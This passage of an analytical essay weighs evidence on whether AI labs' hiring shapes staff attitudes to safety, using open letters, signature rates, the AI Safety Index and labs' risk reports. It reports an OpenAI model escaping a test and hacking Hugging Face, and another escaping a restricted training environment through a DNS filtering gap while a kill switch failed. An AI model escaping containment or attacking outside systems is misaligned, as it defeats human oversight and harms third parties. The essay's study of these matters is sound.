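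Musk gives his staff a different message. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," he told them in February, as quoted by Futurism. He has also argued that his company needs to build powerful AI before others do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found his reason impossible to follow, but the general idea is common. Someone who thinks a dangerous technology is coming anyway may want to be the one who controls it, so an engineer could take all of Musk's warnings seriously and respond by working faster.

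Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also warned about a race that he is taking part in. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Brewster's *'Dario is right'* (2026). Amodei warned that AI models could be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He wanted outside evaluators to have the sort of access that employees have, and companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress. Legum called these proposals relatively toothless and saw no real sign that Anthropic was restraining its own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code that month.

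Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. In late September he said that a company with safety concerns could pause its own work, and that demand would push companies to make AI safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Earlier that month he wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added, as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also thought labs should use most of their computing power to serve users rather than to get AI to improve itself.

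In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg complained that many AI developers talk about doom, and argued that concentrating power in a few hands would be dangerous in itself. Yank-Jacobs (2026), a harsh critic of Zuckerberg, responded in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* with the fair point that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power.

Musk's statements about risk are much closer to Amodei's than to Zuckerberg's. Yet Zuckerberg can at least cite a delayed product, although companies delay products for many reasons and we have only his word for why this one was delayed. Leaders' warnings are therefore a poor guide to how cautious their labs are.

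Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said almost nothing in public about catastrophe. His best-known remarks, in the two interviews with 36Kr and the unverified transcript from May, are mostly about talent, research and cheap, open AI. Chen Deli, one of his senior researchers, said more at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Chen was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He warned that AI could eventually take over most human work, which is a serious worry but a different one from AI escaping control.

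### Staff who disagree with the boss

On 28 July 2026, Zuckerberg presented widely available superintelligence as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The same day, his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition in which employees of leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Zhao added a comment that AI would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks".

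Joel Pobar, the only recruit from Anthropic in Zuckerberg's 2025 memo, also signed. Zhao had come from OpenAI. Their signatures fit the prediction that Meta's star recruits brought their old employers' views with them, but two people are a very small sample, and either could have changed his mind since.

At OpenAI, staff seem to have changed their leaders' behaviour. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, though the company attributes that shift to what it was seeing in its own technology.

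Curi attributes the researchers' influence partly to the 2025 bidding war, which made the best of them very expensive to lose. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. If the investor is right, Meta's enormous pay offers may have given researchers at rival labs who worry about safety more power over their employers. It would also mean that when a leader and staff express similar views, we can't assume the leader held them first.

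### Resignations and complaints

Jacob Coxon signed the July petition while working at Anthropic. By early September he had resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Amodei's essay came out days later, and Legum thought Coxon had partly inspired it. So the lab that screens most openly for commitment to its mission employs people who think it is not careful enough, and at least some of them are willing to say so while still working there. One would expect this if Anthropic's interviewers do look for critical thinking.

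OpenAI's best-known safety resignations came in May 2024, when it disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever left, as Engadget noted, and so did Jan Leike, who had led the team with him. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and moved to Anthropic.

xAI's critics have mostly spoken after leaving. *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, The Verge's article of February 2026, includes the verdict that "safety is a dead org at xAI". Other leavers gave different reasons on X. Vahid Kazemi wrote that all the labs were building the same thing and that it was boring. Another wanted to speed up science, and a third was starting an AI infrastructure company with former colleagues. People who are about to look for investors have good reason to talk about their new idea rather than an old quarrel,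 but they may simply have been bored.

In July 2025, soon after Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler", researchers Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised how xAI handled safety. Both worked for competitors, which is a reason for some caution, although the incident itself was public and embarrassing. Their criticism is evidence about xAI's conduct, but it doesn't show what xAI's own engineers thought, since an engineer who agreed with Barak would have taken a much bigger risk by saying so publicly.

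### Signatures by employer

Open letters come closer to a count. The table draws on The Hill for the 2024 letter, WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* for the military AI letter, and akrolsmir's (2026) saved copy of the July 2026 signatures, titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Date | What signatories wanted | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others; staff count unknown |
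| June 2024 | A right to warn the public about risks | 13 current and former lab employees, 11 of them from OpenAI |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Staff count unknown; heads of the main labs didn't sign |
| February 2026 | No military contracts for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | Google 573, OpenAI 93 |
| July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary | Anthropic 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62, others 18 |

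The July petition grew to 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. In the earlier copy, the 18 signatories from other employers included several from Thinking Machines and one anonymous Mistral employee. Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that xAI was conspicuously missing.

Raw totals favour big companies, so Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, divided them by the number of staff each lab had on LinkedIn.

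| Employer | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures on the evening of 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's staff were therefore about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as DeepMind's. The last comparison overstates DeepMind's signing rate, because its 199 signatures include some from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the staff figure apparently covers only DeepMind. Trask counted signatures by searching the petition's web page for each company's name, so he may have counted some people twice if they left a comment.

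This is probably the best public evidence that Anthropic's staff are more worried than those at another American lab. It fits mission screening, but it also fits several rival explanations, since Amodei and several co-founders signed and an employee might want to follow them.

### What the counts leave out

Signing carried little risk at some labs. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. At Meta, signing meant publicly contradicting the chief executive, so each of the 62 signatures there probably took more conviction. Dawn Song, by then a vice-president at Meta, was one of the signers. No report connects the petition with Meta's decision to part with her Virtue AI team by early October, but nervous colleagues might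 still suspect a link.

The request was also mild. Mowshowitz pointed out that people could sign without wanting a slowdown yet or accepting any particular view of the danger. Among the 70 signatories who left comments, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous but wanted the option to slow down. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". At Meta, Nate Kratzer expected mostly good outcomes, while Michael Tontchev compared facing a rogue superintelligence to a game of chess that people would lose. The signature totals don't show how widely views differ inside each lab.

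A week before the petition, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Many signatories may have been reacting to this incident rather than expressing a belief they held when they were hired.

Signature counts also depend on who could sign and who was asked. The military letter was for staff at Google and OpenAI, which were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Anthropic's absence from the count is therefore not evidence of its employees' views on autonomous weapons. In July, Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, so junior staff may have signed less often because fewer of them were asked.

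DeepSeek's absence from the July count is even less informative. A Chinese researcher who signed would have been asking the American government to lead an effort to control the pace of AI while its export controls were already slowing Chinese labs. Probably few of DeepSeek's staff would have signed, whatever they believed.

Fear of reprisal affects American staff as well. In 2024, six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, and the group complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. By July 2026, 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous, which is under a quarter. Huxiu reports that the organisers checked signatories' identities, so anonymous employees still had to trust the organisers with their names. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi saw the firings as a sign that the company's tolerance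 of dissent has limits.

Companies can also discourage critics without sacking them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar pattern in which idealistic employees speak out, then the company dissolves their team and says the team's work is everyone's responsibility.

### Should AI make the decisions?

Even at a lab full of people worried about AI risk, staff may disagree about what a good outcome would look like. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. She also cited an old slide, made public in a court case, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

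The argument for handing over control starts with cases like driving. If self-driving cars have far fewer accidents than people do, insisting on driving seems irresponsible. Supporters extend this to medicine and disaster prevention, where a worse decision by a human could kill many people. One objection is that everyone wants fewer accidents, whereas governing involves choosing between things that people want to different degrees. Another is that people may be unable to take back control once they hand it over.

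In February, Amodei said that society would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI, but he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI. He later called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills' *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). The Straits Times noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

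Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman had made a similar appeal for human agency. Neither named Anthropic, but both compete with it and had something to gain. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thought it was good.

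"Some employees" could mean a dozen people or a thousand, so the report doesn't show what most of Anthropic's staff want. But it suggests that mission screening lets in at least two kinds of cautious person. One fears powerful AI and wants people to keep control of it permanently, while the other fears badly made AI and wants to build one good enough to trust with important decisions. Both could give sincere and thoughtful answers in a culture interview, and both would accept worthless stock for the sake of safety. They might work together happily for years and then disagree completely about what to do with the system they had built.

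### Two ways to read silence

The lack of public dissent at xAI and DeepSeek could mean that their staff agree with their leaders. This is plausible because people choose where to work, and those who think speed is reckless can go elsewhere. An xAI engineer may also share Musk's view that being first is the safest course. Some critics suspected the companies behind the July petition of trying to change the rules of the race through regulation, and an engineer at a trailing lab might find that suspicion convincing.

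Alternatively, the staff may disagree but fear the consequences of saying so. If only worried people sign petitions, the share of staff who sign is the share who are worried multiplied by the chance that a worried person signs. Depending on how willing worried staff are to sign, Anthropic's 9.8% could mean that a fifth of its staff are worried and about half of those signed, or that nearly everyone is worried and about a tenth signed.

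Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, and the 200 who are worried decide independently whether to sign. If each has a 5% chance of signing, the chance that nobody signs is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 29,000. An empty list would then be strong evidence that the lab has far fewer than 200 worried people. If each has only a 1% chance, because people expect to lose their jobs for signing, the chance that nobody signs is about 13%, and an empty list would be weak evidence.

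In practice, people watch what their colleagues do. Ten employees may be equally worried but differ in how many colleagues must sign before they will. If the first will sign alone, the second after one colleague has, the third after two, and so on, all ten end up signing. But if the first decides to wait for one colleague, nobody signs, even though everyone is as worried as before.

Staff at Google and OpenAI made the same point about the pressure on their companies. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote in February. Anthropic's chief executive was among the signatories, which probably reassured any staff there who did not want to sign alone. At xAI, a worried engineer would apparently have been the first to sign.

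What former employees say can help show whether staff kept silent out of agreement or caution, because people usually risk less by speaking after they leave. Some former xAI employees have complained bitterly, which suggests that at least part of the silence there was caution, though people who leave are more likely to be unhappy than people who stay. This test works badly for DeepSeek because Luo Fuli and Guo Daya, two of its best-known former researchers, now work for Xiaomi and ByteDance, where the political limits on what they can say are much the same.

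## Published safety work as indirect evidence of what a lab believes

Outsiders who can't poll a lab's staff can still read what it publishes. A *safety framework* lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the steps the company will take if it finds them. A *model card* describes a new model, usually with test results, which may cover dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Some labs also publish safety research for other scientists.

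If hiring shapes what staff believe, and their beliefs shape their work, labs whose staff worry more about AI risk should publish more safety work. Either assumption could be wrong. Worried staff may lack the time or permission to publish, and staff who aren't worried may write a safety framework because a law requires one.

### How the AI Safety Index grades labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas.

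"Current harms" covers safety benchmarks and real incidents, while "existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Lab | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
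| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

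Anthropic ranks first, as we would expect if screening staff for commitment to the mission leads to safety work. But its D+ for existential safety is poor for a company founded to address that problem, and the reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the top three labs.

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. xAI failed with a score of 0.65, when 0.7 would have earned a D-. If three experts graded each area, one of them grading xAI a full letter higher in a single area would have raised its score by 1/18, or about 0.056, which is enough to pass.

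Meta scores higher than Zhipu and Alibaba overall, but both Chinese companies score a full letter grade higher than Meta on current harms, the area that depends most on how the models behave. Meta's lead comes from its framework, risk assessments, governance and disclosure, so a lab's overall score partly reflects how much it writes down.

### Objections to the scoring

The institute admits that it can't easily tell a company with bad practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to take companies' claims on trust. It also says the Index may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture, which is most relevant to what staff believe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

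The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's score directly because it is one of the indicators. For the first time, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth to seventh. The missing reply may explain some of that fall, but the reviewers also criticised xAI because people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

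The institute and several of the judges have taken public positions on AI risk. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and endorsing the 2025 statement is another indicator. David Krueger, one of the seven judges, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi have both warned publicly about advanced AI. The judges know the subject well, but a panel that thought extinction far-fetched would probably have graded existential safety differently.

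The reviewers complained that no company had run human uplift trials on the models chosen for the Index. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm. Yet in an October reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in such trials for biology. Both statements could be true if Anthropic ran its trials on other models.

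### What Chinese labs publish

None of the three Chinese companies in the Index (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu) has published its own safety framework. But in December 2024 all three, along with 14 other Chinese companies, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry body, the AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks and be more open about what the models can do. The Index gives a little credit for signing commitments of this kind, though one reviewer called them "generic and used only as a reference".

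In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the closest Chinese equivalent to an American lab's safety framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory tested recent models from several countries and found that none crossed a red line. This is good evidence that some researchers in China take these dangers seriously, but much weaker evidence of what DeepSeek's staff believe, since they didn't write the framework and don't have to follow it.

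DeepSeek published its best-known safety evaluation in September 2025, in a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with the filters on DeepSeek's service. Anyone who downloads the model can leave the filters out. The tests mostly covered harmful answers, not whether a model might escape human control. The team added material on safety after comments from the journal's reviewers, so the evaluation may reflect *Nature*'s standards as much as DeepSeek's worries.

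In 2026 much of the new activity came from the state, including rules for AI services that imitate people and the September framework, which reportedly explicitly addressed loss of control. Among the companies, ByteDance announced its ten-person safety department. The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave, and Zhipu with building some safety research into its products.

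Chinese labs also do safety work that foreigners rarely see. National rules require algorithm filings and security assessments before a service launches, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. As of June, no binding national rule explicitly addressed the risks of the most advanced models. A Chinese lab can therefore employ many people on safety, spend most of their time on forbidden content and data protection, and publish almost nothing.

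### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic publishes far more. Its second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It runs to 186 pages, according to a blogger's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an 11-month gap in one of its classifiers, a program that screens for dangerous uses related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was honest to publish the lapse, but taking so long to notice it doesn't suggest unusual care.

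In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight because they had only the company's internal version of the report to go on. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but did neither.

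METR has twice criticized another part of Anthropic's argument, on the risks of AI that automates research. It concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

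Outsiders can't check all published safety work. Anthropic gave METR internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material because it could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

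DeepSeek publishes too little to be reviewed in this way, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is less careful. But the report is weak evidence that Anthropic's staff are worried. It concludes that current models pose little danger, which suited a company about to sell shares. An employee could agree with all of it and still expect next year's model to be disastrous.

Anthropic has also weakened its central promise, made in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Under the current version, it would only consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The Index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated in similar ways. Amodei defended Anthropic's change as necessary for flexibility, and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as strict biological safeguards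 and a delay to its Mythos model.

The timing fits poorly with the hiring hypothesis. Anthropic's interview reportedly became tougher in 2025, with the question about worthless stock, and the promise became weaker afterwards. Mission-minded staff might have preferred the new policy, because many of them think a careful lab has to stay at the frontier to influence the others, or they may have disliked it and lost the argument. Competition is a simpler explanation, since four labs that hire differently all moved in the same direction.

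### OpenAI's two pauses

A lab gives up more by pausing training than by publishing a document, so a pause should be better evidence of concern. OpenAI, which hires through a mixture of filters, stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links that pause to the model that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

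On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, it used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and the kill switch failed. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. By November the company could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

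Neither pause shows that OpenAI's staff were more worried than staff at a lab that hadn't had an escape. The September pause was a response to an accident, much as an airline grounds its planes after a serious fault whatever its pilots think about flying. The August pause is a little more revealing, because OpenAI acted partly on a test result that suggested future danger, but managers made that decision when regulators and the press were already asking about Hugging Face.

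### Law and other rival causes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Of the nine labs in the Index, only the five that belong to American companies have a framework.

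Legal requirements can't explain the first safety frameworks, because Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, nearly two years before California's governor signed SB 53. So those frameworks are better evidence of what the companies' leaders believed than anything they have published since.

Some invented numbers show how much a law changes what a document tells us. Suppose we think a lab is equally likely to be worried or unworried. Without a law, 90% of worried labs and 30% of unworried ones publish a framework. Then

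chance that a lab with a framework is worried = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

Once a law makes all the worried labs and 95% of the unworried ones publish, the same calculation gives a 51% chance that a lab with a published framework is worried, so publishing is almost no evidence of worry. A lab's actions beyond its legal duty then become more informative. A company may promise less when a court can enforce its promises. Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for compliance alongside its main policy. Mowshowitz reports that one critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that the compliance framework contains no binding rules about models used only inside the company.

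A lab's distance from the frontier also affects what safety results it can publish. Because OpenAI had built Astra, it could report that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. When the institute chose its nine companies in April, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten for capability, so its researchers may have had fewer alarming results to publish.

Releasing open models can lower a lab's grade too. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard for an open model. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Mistral all release open models, and they are also the only labs without frameworks and the only ones from outside the United States. With only nine companies, nobody can separate these explanations statistically.

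A lab's size also affects how much safety work it can publish. If 2% of staff at every lab worked on safety, Anthropic would have about 111 safety staff, based on its 5,567 staff on LinkedIn, and DeepSeek would have about six. Anthropic could then publish 18 times as much safety work even if its average employee were no more worried about risk. Customers may widen the gap, because a bank or ministry buying AI can ask for safety documents before it signs, while someone who downloads a free chatbot rarely does.

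### Two pairs of labs and one change of staff

DeepSeek and Zhipu seem to hire in similar ways, as far as outsiders can tell. Both advertise mainly for people with little experience, and no account of hiring at either lab mentions a question about catastrophe. They also operate in the same country under the same laws, and both release open models. None of these similarities can explain why Zhipu scored 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47. Zhipu answered the questionnaire and did better on current harms. Pressure from its government customers, or Tang Jie's interest in international cooperation on safety, could account for the gap. But almost nothing is known about Zhipu's interviews, so a hidden difference in hiring might still explain it.

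xAI and DeepSeek hire very differently, but both got an F, and at 0.18 points the gap between them is less than half the gap between DeepSeek and Zhipu. This counts against the idea that hiring largely determines safety output, though not by much. A few changed grades could close either gap, and the two labs failed for different reasons. xAI has a published framework with thresholds, which the reviewers considered non-binding in practice, and a terrible record of harm. DeepSeek has no framework and left the reviewers with little to assess.

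Meta is a useful case because its staff changed. Within about a year of its recruiting drive, it rose from sixth to fourth in the Index, and its grade rose from D to D+. The reviewers noticed that it had begun to engage with the risks of advanced AI after its change of leadership. Meta also joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents inside the companies. This fits the prediction that recruits from OpenAI brought their old employer's habits. But SB 53 took effect during the same period, Meta's models improved, and Meta overtook xAI and Zhipu partly because their grades fell.

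### What the documents reveal about staff

Very few of a lab's employees write its safety documents. If 50 people worked on Anthropic's risk report, they would be less than 1% of its staff, and managers and lawyers would still have decided what to publish. A safety framework is therefore better evidence of what a company's leaders are willing to promise than of what its engineers think.

The Index's closest measure of staff opinion is whether employees can safely report a problem. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies. Meta's policy looked reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. Such agreements can make a lab look more united than it is.

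Research papers may reveal more about individuals, provided the researchers chose their own topics. Someone at Anthropic who publishes on how to control a model may just be doing the job they were hired for. If many DeepSeek researchers feared losing control of AI, some would probably have studied it in the free time they reportedly have. But the Index's reviewers found little evidence that the company engages with existential safety. This is a better reason than DeepSeek's lack of a framework to think its staff are relaxed about the risk, although anyone who did study it would probably still need the company's permission to publish.
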